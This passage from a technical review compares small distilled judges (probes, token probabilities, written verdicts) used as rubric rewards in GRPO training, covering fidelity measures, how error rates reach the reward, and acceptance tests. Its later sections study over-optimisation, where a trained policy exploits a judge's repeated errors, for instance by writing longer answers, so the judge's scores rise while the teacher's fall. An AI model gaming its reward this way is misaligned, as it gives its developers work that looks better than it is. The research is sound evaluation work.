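5. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the binary cross-entropy, which here is −log of the probability that the probe gives to GPT-4o's verdict. The team also weighted the two classes to correct for their unequal numbers.

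For Qwen3-1.7B, w and b come to about 2,000 numbers, against 1.7 billion in the model itself.

Token-probability scoring works in a similar way to a probe. A language model scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the numbers in its final hidden state, so log P(Yes) − log P(No) is also a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights come from general training on text, whereas a probe learns its own weights for grading and can use an earlier layer.

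With prefix caching, the probe can score one response on ten criteria by processing 1,900 tokens and generating none. In Xie and colleagues' timing check, a 1.7-billion-parameter probe judge took 0.08 seconds per criterion, while an 8-billion-parameter judge that generated its verdicts took 1.28 seconds, 16 times as long. The larger judge has 4.7 times as many parameters, so if time is proportional to size, the form of the output accounts for a factor of only about 3.4.

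### How the output forms compared

Xie and colleagues tested three forms of output with the same untuned models. These are the macro-F1 scores against GPT-4o's labels on science questions:

| Model | Written verdict | Token probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

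Without a probe, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did not do much better than a judge that always answered "yes", which would score about 0.38. The model's error counts imply that it wrote "yes" for about nine criteria in ten, whereas GPT-4o passed slightly more than six in ten. The smallest judge with a probe did better than the largest model using either of the other forms of verdict.

The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because only the probe learned from GPT-4o's labels. Xie and colleagues trained it on 1,000 labelled questions and used another 200 to choose its cut-off between "yes" and "no". The token-probability judge used a fixed cut-off of 0.5. A judge that is too lenient can rank criteria correctly and still do badly with that cut-off, because almost all its scores are above it. Choosing a better cut-off would take perhaps a few hundred labels, but they did not report testing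 one.

The prompts for written verdicts also put the criterion before the response instead of after it. But this difference can't explain most of the gap at 1.7 billion parameters, because the token-probability judge scored 0.449 with almost the same prompt as the probe.

The fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B is a fairer comparison for the probe because it was trained on the same labels. It scored 0.708 with written verdicts, 13 points below the probe. Some of that gap may arise because the fine-tuned model was tested in a different format from the one it was trained on, while the probe was not. Fine-tuning the model on single criteria would show whether this is the case.

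A probe on the fine-tuned model scored 0.828, compared with 0.835 for a probe on the original model. At each of the other three sizes, the two probes also scored within a point of each other. Fine-tuning seems to have improved what the model wrote without adding much that a classifier could use, so a team that plans to use a probe can probably skip fine-tuning.

On the easier PointRubric data, written verdicts from the fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model beat a probe on the original model, 0.902 to 0.875. For the untuned 8-billion-parameter model, the three output forms scored close together, at 0.888, 0.907 and 0.914. The choice of output matters most when the model is small and its written verdicts are poor.

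Even on the science questions, the written verdict was right and the probe wrong for 7.8% of criteria. One question asked about a particle bound by an infinitely narrow well. The response gave a wavefunction that decays exponentially on both sides, as a criterion required, but the probe marked the criterion as unmet. A probe gives only a probability, so a person checking its decision has no stated reason to examine.

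### Labels, layers and pooling

A probe needs few labels. Xie and colleagues varied the number of training questions, each with two graded responses, for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training questions | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.767 |
| 100 | 0.805 |
| 250 | 0.818 |
| 500 | 0.828 |
| 1,000 | 0.834 |

These counts appear to leave out the 200 development questions used to choose the layer and the cut-off. With those questions included, the labels for the 100-question probe cost about $2.91. Going from 100 to 1,000 questions added three points for about $9 more, which is worth paying for a judge that will give millions of verdicts.

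The choice of layer hardly matters in the second half of the network. Of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers, layer 16 did best on the development questions, and it scored 0.833 on the test questions. Every later layer scored between 0.828 and 0.841. Since a probe on layer 16 doesn't need the 12 layers above it, a server could skip them and save up to about 40% of the computation.

The results for the early layers are less reassuring. A probe on the first layer scored 0.738, higher than the fine-tuned model's written verdicts. One layer can do little more than mix information about individual words, so this probe probably relied on surface cues. For example, the reference answers and Qwen3-4B's responses may differ in length and style as well as quality, and some kinds of criteria may be easier to meet than others. The later layers added only about ten points. A team can check its own data by fitting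 a probe to the first layer and seeing how much the later layers add.

Averaging the hidden states of all the tokens, instead of using the last one, lowered the score from 0.834 to 0.761. This is probably because the criterion came after the response, so most of the averaged states contained no information about it. More complex classifiers made little difference. A neural network with 64 hidden units scored 0.840, and averaging the last token's hidden states over the final four layers gave 0.839.

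### Soft scores from a judge that reasons

A judge that writes its reasoning first seldom gives useful token probabilities, because the reasoning has usually settled the verdict already. A team could run the judge ten times and use the share of "yes" verdicts, but that takes ten times the compute. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) instead used a linear probe to estimate the probability that a verdict was correct. The judges compared two responses, wrote out their reasoning and stated a confidence before the verdict, and the probe took the last token's hidden state as input. Training minimised the squared difference between the probe's estimate and 1 for a correct verdict or 0 for a wrong one.

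For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge on tasks with objectively correct answers, the probe's estimates differed from the judge's actual accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on average. The gap was 13.1 points for the judge's stated confidence and 20.8 for agreement among ten attempts. On RewardBench, an easier test that the probe had not been trained on, the probe underestimated the judge's accuracy. Its gap there was 6.7 points, compared with 4.5 for stated confidence.

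A team could use such an estimate as a rubric reward by taking it directly when the verdict is "yes" and subtracting it from 1 when the verdict is "no". Underconfidence that pulls every probability towards 0.5 by the same proportion would do no harm, because GRPO cancels it. Radharapu and colleagues tested only comparisons between two responses, so the accuracy of these estimates for single criteria is unknown.

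### Several scores from one reading

*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and leaves the criteria out of the model's input, which contains only the prompt and the response. Five linear probes, or heads, use the same hidden states to score the response from 1 to 5 for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context, and the reward is the average of the five scores. The team first fine-tuned the underlying model on about 95,000 pairs of responses with a known preference. The training targets for the five scores were the averaged scores of two large models on 18,800 responses.

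The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 68.1% on four tests that involved choosing the better response. A single probe trained on the average mark reached 67.0%, so separate marks helped a little. Scoring 1,000 pairs took 788 seconds, compared with 3,337 seconds for OpenRubric-8B, which writes a rubric and then a comparison.

The time saved over a probe that reads each criterion is much smaller. With prefix caching, leaving out ten criteria cuts the tokens read per response from 1,900 to 1,500, or by about a fifth. But the judge then has no criteria specific to the prompt. In the collision-time exercise, the accuracy head would have to detect without them that the velocity needs converting.

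The heads may also be more sensitive to presentation than to facts. The team had a language model make five damaged versions of each of 200 good answers, one for each quality, and people checked the edits. On average, each type of edit lowered the mark for its target quality the most, but the drop was 0.93 points for clarity and only 0.15 for accuracy. The clarity edits may have been more severe. They also lowered the compliance mark by 0.86, so the five marks are far from independent.

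Tencent's Yuanbao Search combines a judge that writes a rationale with a model that only outputs scores. In *From Relevance to Utility*, Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026) first distilled a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 4-billion-parameter judge that reads a search query, a document and a rubric, then writes a grade from 0 to 3 with a rationale. Harder training examples and reinforcement learning raised the share of document pairs the judge ordered correctly, excluding ties, from 81.8% to 82.8%.

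The judge's grades then served as labels for a second 4-billion-parameter model, which ranks roughly a thousand documents per query without being given the rubric. It has four scoring heads, for utility, authority, freshness and quality. Only the utility head learns from the rubric-based grades, though Lu and colleagues call all four heads rubric-aligned. The live system uses only the utility head. The other three learn from Tencent's existing signals and are meant to improve the hidden states that all four share. In blind comparisons during a live test, answers based on the new ranking beat the old system's answers more often than they lost to them, by 3.9 percentage points.

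A fixed scoring head suits a search engine, which has to score huge numbers of documents in a fraction of a second. When Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the model that selects the final three to eight documents, they had a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, score each selection against the rubric instead of using a scoring head for the reward.

### Which form to try first

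A team can test several forms of output on the same labelled responses, so it doesn't have to choose one in advance. For rubrics written for each prompt, it makes sense to start with token probabilities and a probe, fitting a cut-off for each on the same labels. If they perform about equally, token probabilities are the easier choice, because common serving software returns them, whereas getting the hidden states for a probe often takes extra code. If both fail on criteria that involve a calculation or several steps, the team can add short reasoning for those criteria alone.

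In the table, writing times assume 20 milliseconds per token and exclude the time to read the input.

| Output | Writing time per verdict | Training needed | What a person can inspect | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, then a verdict | 0.9 to 20 s | Works untuned, but gains from fine-tuning on the teacher's reasoning | The written argument and the verdict | Very long or malformed answers |
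| Written verdict only | About 0.02 s for one token | Fine-tuning, for small models | The verdict | Too many "yes" verdicts from small untuned models; tied scores |
| Token probability | None | None, though fitting a cut-off may help | A probability for each criterion | Same leniency at a cut-off of 0.5; high scores for empty programs |
| Probe on each criterion | None | Labels for about 100 questions or more, plus some for choosing the layer | A probability for each criterion | Misses some plainly met criteria; may rely on surface cues |
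| Fixed scoring heads | None | Thousands of graded responses | One mark per broad quality | Can't check prompt-specific criteria; weak response to factual errors |

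## Measuring how closely the small judge follows the large one

Fidelity is how closely the student judge's verdicts and scores match the teacher's when both grade the same held-out responses. The choice of measure matters because a student's errors can lower its fidelity score without changing the advantages in GRPO, or badly distort the advantages while hardly lowering the score.

### What each measure misses

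Criterion accuracy is the share of verdicts on which student and teacher agree. It can be misleading when most verdicts are the same. Suppose the teacher passes 850 of 1,000 criteria and two students grade the same ones:

| Teacher's verdict | Student A: yes | Student A: no | Student B: yes | Student B: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (850) | 845 | 5 | 735 | 115 |
| No (150) | 140 | 10 | 30 | 120 |

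Both students have an accuracy of 85.5%, but student A passes almost everything and catches only 10 of the 150 failures. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, reflects this difference. The F1 score for a verdict is 2m/(2m + d), where m is the number of matches on that verdict and d is the total number of disagreements. Student A scores 1,690/1,835 = 0.92 for "yes" and 20/165 = 0.12 for "no", so its macro-F1 is 0.52. Student B's is 0.77. Cohen's kappa is 0.10 for A and 0.54 for B.

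Real judges can be as bad as student A. The untuned Qwen3-1.7B's written verdicts matched GPT-4o's on 59% of science criteria. Xie and colleagues' error counts and macro-F1 imply that the small model wrote "yes" about as often for criteria GPT-4o judged unmet as for those it judged met, so its verdicts gave almost no information about GPT-4o's.

For marks on a scale, Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which they multiplied by 100:

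α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average squared difference between the two judges' marks for the same response, and Dₑ is the average squared difference between two marks drawn at random from the whole set. If Dₒ is 1 and the marks have a standard deviation of 2, then Dₑ is 8 and alpha is 0.875. If the standard deviation is 1, the same Dₒ gives an alpha of 0.5. Liu and colleagues tested their judges on 738 responses from many models. Rollouts from one policy on one prompt vary less, so alpha would probably be lower for them.

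Two other measures compare total scores. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the student's score and the teacher's, and correlation measures how consistently the two scores rise and fall together. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, its scores were 0.17 too high on average, but their rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.81. GRPO would cancel a constant offset of 0.17, so mean absolute error makes a judge with such an offset look worse than it is.

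Correlation across all responses can make the student look better than it is. Suppose the teacher's average score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.25, and rollouts for the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 0.10. A student that gave every rollout its prompt's average score would have a correlation of 0.93 with the teacher, but its scores would give GRPO no training signal.

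The most useful measure for GRPO is the correlation between the two judges' scores within each group of rollouts, averaged over groups. It equals the average product of the advantages that the two judges would assign. A simpler alternative is the share of pairs within a group that both judges put in the same order. Xie and colleagues' probe ordered 89% of science pairs correctly, but that is probably too high to expect here, because each pair compared a reference answer with a Qwen3-4B response, and two rollouts from one policy are usually closer in quality.

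### How reliable the teacher is

A student can match its teacher only as closely as the teacher matches its own verdicts when it grades the same response again. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatic rubric writing, used GPT-5 mini to grade the same responses eight times. It also compared the model's verdicts with those of experts on more than 3,400 criteria from professional tasks. The table shows these results alongside those of Xie and colleagues and of Rao and Callison-Burch.

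| Judges compared | Agreement on criteria | Other measure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 97.2% | kappa 0.943 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 90.9%, by weight | same preference in 96% of pairs |
| GPT-4o with GPT-5 | 85.3% | macro-F1 0.853 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 3 Flash | 78.5% | kappa 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini with experts | not reported | kappa 0.581 |

Of these figures, GPT-5 mini's 97.2% is the closest to a true ceiling. A student that always gave the teacher's most common verdict on each item would match between 97% and 99% of the teacher's single gradings. Other teachers may be much less stable. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) regraded responses with several judges that give grades instead of yes/no verdicts, and their self-agreement ranged from 0.41 to 1.00.

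The score of 0.853 between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is a useful reference point, but a student trained on GPT-4o's labels can exceed it by learning habits that GPT-5 doesn't share. Xie and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter probe scored 0.864 against GPT-4o, though on a different sample. The total scores from GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed by 0.125 on average, so even two strong judges can disagree about a response by more than one criterion in ten.

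The 90.9% agreement in the human check is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 600 verdicts checked came from PointRubric, where a judge that only recognised off-topic answers would already be right on about 85% of the criterion weight. Most of the disagreements were about qualities such as completeness and clarity.

GPT-5 mini agreed with itself far more than it agreed with experts, so a consistent teacher can still be wrong. On a subset of 367 criteria, people without the relevant expertise agreed with experts even less than GPT-5 mini did, with a kappa of 0.281 against 0.455. Checks by non-experts may therefore reveal little about a teacher's mistakes on specialised work.

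### How wrong verdicts reach the reward

Consider a student that gets 15% of verdicts wrong at random, whether the correct answer is yes or no. It passes a met criterion with probability 0.85 and an unmet one with probability 0.15. With ten equal criteria and a teacher score of R, its expected score is

0.85R + 0.15(1 − R) = 0.15 + 0.7R

GRPO cancels the constant 0.15. The factor 0.7 shrinks every difference between rollouts to 70% of its true size, so a gap of 0.20 becomes 0.14. GRPO would cancel the shrinkage too if the scores had no noise, because it divides by their standard deviation.

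But the scores do have noise. Each verdict has a variance of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, so the average of ten has a standard deviation of √(0.1275/10), or about 0.11. A realistic spread of true scores within a group is about 0.10. Late in one of Xie and colleagues' runs, the rewards from an 8-billion-parameter judge had an average within-group standard deviation of 0.102, though this includes that judge's own noise. After shrinking, a true spread of 0.10 becomes 0.07, which is smaller than the noise. The expected correlation within a group is then

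0.07 / √(0.07² + 0.113²) ≈ 0.53

Lower error rates help in two ways, by shrinking the differences less and by adding less noise:

| Wrong verdicts | True differences shrink to | Noise (standard deviation) | Within-group correlation | Chance of correctly ordering two rollouts 0.2 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 0.07 | 0.79 | 97% |
| 10% | 80% | 0.09 | 0.64 | 88% |
| 15% | 70% | 0.11 | 0.53 | 81% |

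If the two kinds of error have different rates, the shrinkage factor is 1 minus the false-pass rate minus the false-fail rate. When the factor is zero, the student's verdicts are unrelated to the teacher's, and when it is below zero, they are negatively correlated. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) derives the same factor for the effect of a noisy verifier on a reward for varied answers.

The error counts for Xie and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter probe on science questions imply that it failed about 14% of the criteria that GPT-4o passed and passed about 18% of those that GPT-4o failed. Its factor is about 0.67, close to that of the 15% example. However, the probe's rewards may be less noisy than the table suggests because they use probabilities, so a borderline mistake moves the score by less than a whole criterion.

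#### Errors that rise and fall together

The calculation unrealistically assumes that the errors are independent. If the student's overall assessment of a response affects all ten verdicts, its errors add up instead of averaging out. With a correlation of 0.2 between the errors on different criteria, the noise rises from 0.11 to 0.19.

Errors that all the rollouts in a group share do less harm, because GRPO ignores a constant added to every score. Tkachenko and colleagues' results show how much judges can differ in level without disagreeing about which responses are better. Three judges graded the same medical answers from two policies:

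| Judge | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.648 | 0.675 | 0.027 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.536 | 0.571 | 0.035 |

The most generous judge scored each policy about 0.17 higher than the strictest, but all three found a similar gap between the policies.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between checkers' errors on eight answers to the same maths question. The checkers were simple programs, and question difficulty may explain part of the correlation. If a student's score errors had the same correlation, the noise within a group would fall from 0.11 to about 0.08.

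A shared error is harmless only when the correct verdict is the same for every rollout. If three of the eight rollouts meet the criterion and the student passes all eight, the constant still cancels, but those three lose their advantage on that criterion.

#### Random and repeated errors

Random errors partly average out over many training steps. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors to rewards from unit tests. The policy's best average test reward was 0.892 with 5% false passes and 5% false fails, and 0.899 with 15% of each. It fell to 0.781 only at 50% of each, which made the verdicts random. A within-group correlation of 0.53 may therefore be enough if the errors are random.

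A distilled judge's errors do more harm than random ones because they repeat. If the judge passes any answer that mentions the right topic, it will do so at every training step, and the policy can learn to exploit this. Xin cites work by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic verifier errors made training stall or collapse, depending on the pattern of errors and not just their overall rate.

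### False passes and false fails

Student judges of similar accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. The untuned Qwen3-1.7B mostly made false passes, such as the one for the incomplete answer about stellar fusion. The probe's errors were more balanced. It made false passes on 6.7% of all criteria and false fails, such as the one on the wavefunction, on 9.0%.

A single mistake on a heavily weighted criterion can matter a great deal. In the collision-time example, with the guessed weight of 5 out of 22, a false pass on the velocity criterion would raise a wrong answer's score from 0.773 to a perfect 1. A team should therefore also measure agreement with each criterion weighted by its importance.

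False passes may do more harm than false fails. *The Illusion of Diversity* retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and injected errors into its rewards. The model's average score on six benchmarks was 48.4 with no injected errors, 47.8 with 10% false fails and 46.8 with 10% false passes. A plausible reason is that a false pass rewards a fault the policy can repeat, whereas a false fail only withholds a reward from a good response.

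The evidence is thin, though. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* also found a slightly lower peak with many false passes (0.878) than with many false fails (0.896), but warns against generalizing from its results. The runs used one random seed, and equal false-pass and false-fail rates produce different numbers of mistakes unless half the answers are correct.

Some criteria are harder than others for the same judge. Rao and Callison-Burch's two judges disagreed on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis, but only 14–15% of those about depth or listing items. In the chatbot test, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the responses labelled too short, but only 14% of those labelled too long. An average over all criteria would hide such a weakness, and a policy could exploit it by writing longer responses.

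### Unfamiliar responses and subjects

The small judge can follow the large one much less closely on unfamiliar responses than on familiar ones. Adding answers from Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B lowered the probe's macro-F1 from 0.835 to 0.741 and its accuracy from about 84% to 74.6%, which implies an accuracy of only about 65% on the new answers alone. GPT-4o seems to have marked more than half the criteria as unmet for those answers, so a judge that always answered "no" might not have done much worse.

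A change of subject had a smaller effect. Xie and colleagues trained one probe on science questions and another on medical questions, using 350 training questions for each, then tested both on both subjects:

| Test questions | Measure | Science probe | Medical probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Macro-F1 | 0.754 | 0.702 |
| Science | Mean error of total score | 0.187 | 0.240 |
| Science | Correlation of total scores | 0.720 | 0.580 |
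| Medicine | Macro-F1 | 0.718 | 0.782 |
| Medicine | Mean error of total score | 0.091 | 0.140 |
| Medicine | Correlation of total scores | 0.789 | 0.620 |

The science probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.754 to 0.718 on medicine. In a fairer comparison, on the same test questions, it scored 6.4 points below the medical probe, but its total scores were closer to GPT-4o's. Choosing by macro-F1 would therefore give a different probe than choosing by total scores, and neither measure shows which probe ranks rollouts better within a group.

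#### Whether fine-tuned judges are narrow

Even before rubric rewards, researchers doubted that small judges would work well outside their training data. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four fine-tuned judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On their own test sets, the judges did about as well as GPT-4. On JudgeLM's test set, for example, JudgeLM scored 82.4% and GPT-4 scored 84.2%.

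The judges did much worse on pairs in which the wrong answer was more polished than the right one. Across four sets of such pairs, JudgeLM chose the right answer in 23–47% of cases and GPT-4 in 64–77%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so JudgeLM chose the polished wrong answer more often than the right one.

Huang and colleagues also prompted a judge called Auto-J to check specifically for factual errors. It scored 58.3% on a question-answering test, compared with 59.6% using its original, general prompt. They concluded that fine-tuning had turned these models into single-task classifiers that no longer followed new instructions. This is worrying for rubric grading, because a judge with the same flaw would give similar verdicts whatever the criterion was.

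These judges were built on early open models, so the figures are out of date, but the problem remains. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges did much worse on questions they had not seen in training. Judges trained on older responses also did worse on responses from newer, stronger models. Training on newer responses helped considerably and only slightly reduced accuracy on older ones. The probe's moderate loss between science and medicine is more encouraging, but both datasets use the same rubric format.

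A team can test for Auto-J's flaw by replacing each criterion with a specific one from an unrelated prompt. A response about gas molecules should almost never meet a criterion about the solubility of boric acid. If the student still marks many of the swapped criteria as met, it is judging the response's general quality.

### Losses from serving

The student in the training run may differ from the one the team tested. To save memory, many teams store a model's parameters in 4 bits instead of 16. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, measured how this changes a judge's choice between two responses. They tested four methods of compression on reward models from one family:

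| Model | Choices changed by 4-bit storage | Loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.8–12.3% | 2.1–5.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.6–6.2% | 1.0–3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.2–2.3% | 0.4–0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1–1.6% | 0.1–0.7 |

Accuracy can barely move even when a model's choices change. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model changed 119 of 2,985 choices, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, so its accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points. Most changes affected pairs with similar scores, which are common among rollouts from one policy.

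Compression harms the smallest models most, and it saves less memory on them than on larger models. A 1.7-billion-parameter model takes up only about 3.4 GB at 16 bits, so a team can usually leave it uncompressed. A team that does compress a probe judge should probably fit the probe to the compressed model's hidden states. Shewale and colleagues did not test probes, yes/no verdicts on criteria or 8-bit storage.

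The teacher can change in the same way. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* warns that services that route requests to several providers may offer versions of a model with different levels of compression under one name, and switch between them without notice. A team should choose a single provider as well as a single model before collecting labels. Otherwise, some of the student's apparent errors will come from changes in the teacher.

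Length limits are another possible source of error. Xie and colleagues stopped the policy's responses at 1,536 tokens, so a judge could receive an unfinished answer. They don't report how many responses reached the limit or how it affected agreement with GPT-4o. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports that penalising cut-off responses adds noise to the reward. Leaving them out of the update helped when the length limit was short but not when it was long. Those results concern policy training, and nobody appears to have measured how cut-off responses affect a rubric judge's fidelity. A team can measure this by having both judges grade some long responses, first whole and then cut short.

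### An acceptance test

In the running example, a step has 64 prompts, eight rollouts per prompt and ten criteria per rubric. A team can test a student on two batches of this size, using prompts left out of the student's training. One batch should come from the starting policy and the other from a stronger model or the end of an earlier run. Having the teacher grade both batches twice would cost about $13 at the rate Xie and colleagues paid, 64 cents per thousand labels.

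The student should run exactly as it will in training, with the same prompt, precision and length limits. Reasonable pass marks would be:

| Check | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Teacher's agreement with itself | At least 95% of verdicts |
| False-pass rate plus false-fail rate | At most 0.35 in each batch |
| Average within-group correlation with the teacher | At least 0.5 in each batch |
| Criteria swapped in from unrelated prompts | Student fails at least 90% |
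| Time to give 5,120 verdicts under full load | At most 40 seconds |

These numbers are judgement calls based on the noise calculation, not established standards. Xie and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter probe, which was later used to train a policy successfully, narrowly passes the limit of 0.35. With 64 groups, the average correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.08, so a student that scores 0.52 needs a larger test.

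Correlation is undefined for groups in which the teacher gives all eight rollouts the same score, so the team should count those groups separately. Any spread in the student's scores within them is noise, and GRPO will magnify it. The team should also run the same checks on the untrained small model, since distillation has achieved nothing if that model does as well as the student.

If the student fails only on the second batch, the obvious remedy is to label more responses of that kind. If the student gives yes/no verdicts and has far more false passes than false fails, a stricter cut-off may help. If it passes unrelated criteria, it has a more basic fault, and the team should change the student's training data or output format before trying it on a policy.

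## What happens when a policy is trained on the small judge's scores

A student judge can agree closely with its teacher on held-out responses and still produce a poor policy, because training keeps shifting the policy's answers toward whatever the student rewards. If the student overrates those answers, its score rises while the teacher's score stalls or falls. This is called over-optimisation. To check for it, a team has to train a policy on the student's scores and grade the policy's answers with something other than the student.

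Two experiments trained policies on scores from small judges distilled from a known teacher, and their results seem to conflict. Xie and colleagues found that training on scores from a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved the policy substantially. Liu and colleagues found that most of their small judges eventually made the policy worse.

### One policy, five judges

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 science prompts from RaR-Science, with 8 prompts per step and 4 rollouts per prompt. They repeated the run with five reward judges and kept everything else the same. Four of the judges were probes trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. The fifth was an untuned Qwen3-8B that wrote a verdict for each criterion without reasoning first. After 800 steps, GPT-4o graded each policy's answers to 100 held-out prompts.

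| Reward judge | GPT-4o's score for the policy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B written verdicts, untuned | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

Training on any of the five judges' scores more than doubled the policy's score. The 8-billion-parameter probe produced the worst policy, even though it had agreed with GPT-4o most closely on fixed responses.

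Some of the ranking may be chance. Each judge had one run with one random seed, and the confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test prompts. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe beat the written verdicts by 0.049, roughly one standard error if the two sets of scores are independent. The two policies' scores on single questions differed far more. On a question about chemical potential, the probe-trained policy scored 0.833 and the policy trained on written verdicts scored −0.042. On a question about azeotropes (liquid mixtures that boil without changing composition), the probe-trained policy scored 0.167 and the other scored 0.792. Seven differences as large as the first would account for the whole gap. The difference of 0.137 between the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter probes is harder to attribute to chance, because it is almost three standard errors.

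The comparison also favours the probes because, unlike the untuned judge, they had learned from GPT-4o, which did the final grading. The result is therefore stronger evidence about distillation than about probes as such. The team also tried other checkpoints, response lengths and amounts of probe data before settling on the shared setup. They don't report those runs, so it is hard to know whether the setup suits one judge better than another.

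The largest omission is a policy trained on GPT-4o's own scores. Without one, the experiment can't show how much quality the team gave up by replacing GPT-4o with a student. Grading the 800 × 32 = 25,600 responses needed for that run would have cost only about $125, at the half a cent per response that the team paid for GPT-4o's labels.

### Whether people saw the improvement

The team also used human annotation to compare the starting policy with the one trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter probe's scores. For each of 100 prompts, an annotator saw both answers in random order, without knowing which model had written which.

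| | Trained policy better | Starting policy better | Tie | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 72 | 6 | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-4o's rubric scores | 80 | 9 | 11 | – |

When both expressed a preference, they agreed in 69 of 72 cases. The improvement is probably real, but the comparison was easy because the starting policy was a base model, which has had little training in answering questions and sometimes doesn't attempt an answer. On a question about the partial pressures of gases, for example, the starting policy repeated definitions and scored 0, while the trained policy solved both parts and scored 1.

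The annotators were on the research team and could see the reference answer and the titles of the criteria, so their preferences weren't independent of the rubric. The audit supports training on the probe over not training at all. It doesn't show whether the probe was the best of the five judges, because the annotators didn't compare the trained policies with one another.

On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the same policy improved from 33.5% to 38.8%, averaged over four orderings of the answer options. That is about ten more correct answers out of 198. The gain is small, but it matters because the test is scored without a rubric or a judge.

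### Why a tenfold cut in judge time saved so little

The probe used far less judge time than the written verdicts, but the run didn't finish much sooner:

| | 1.7B probe | 8B written verdicts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge time | 2.33 h | 24.98 h | 10.7 |
| Elapsed time | 8 h 52 min | 11 h 12 min | 1.26 |

With written verdicts, total judge time was more than twice the length of the run, so many calls must have overlapped. The probe cut judge time by 22.65 hours and shortened the run by 2 hours 20 minutes, or about one hour for every ten hours of judge time saved.

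If about ten calls ran at once throughout, grading took roughly 2.6 hours of the slower run and 15 minutes of the faster one. The other 8.6 hours or so of each run went to writing rollouts, updating the policy and saving checkpoints, which a faster judge would not shorten. By this estimate, an instant judge would have saved only another 15 minutes. The estimate assumes that the two policies took equally long to write their responses, which may not be quite true.

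The saving in judge time would matter more to a team with little spare hardware. If judge calls could not run in parallel, the saving would shorten the run by the full 22.65 hours.

### How the most accurate probe failed

To see why the 8-billion-parameter probe did so badly, Xie and colleagues looked at eight groups of four rollouts from step 800 of three runs. The last column repeats GPT-4o's scores on the test prompts.

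| Reward judge | Judge's average score | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with all four scores above 0.95 | GPT-4o's score for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 | 0.643 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 | 0.594 |

The larger probe gave almost the maximum score to every rollout in every group, so GRPO had no meaningful differences to rank. The updates may have continued anyway, because GRPO can turn even score differences of 0.0005 into advantages of normal size. In that case, the policy would have been learning from tiny fluctuations in the probe's output.

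Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can order every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy very slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the speed of learning also depends on how far apart they are. In their analysis, the minimum time for the reward to rise by a given amount grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes that minimum ten times longer. The proof uses exact gradients and doesn't include GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

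Razin and colleagues also concluded that a reward model may separate one policy's responses well but barely separate another's, so a test on a fixed set of responses can miss the problem. In some of their experiments, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward, because the imperfect model spread the scores out more. Training on GPT-4o's own scores might therefore not have produced the best policy in Xie and colleagues' experiment.

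But saturation can't be the whole explanation. A judge should give four perfect answers the same high score, but these answers were far from perfect. GPT-4o gave the policy that scored 1.000 on the larger probe about half that. The smaller probe's scores were also too high, by about 0.27, while the written verdicts were too high by only 0.11. The two columns come from different prompts, and eight groups are a small sample, but differences this large suggest that both probe-trained policies had started to over-optimise.

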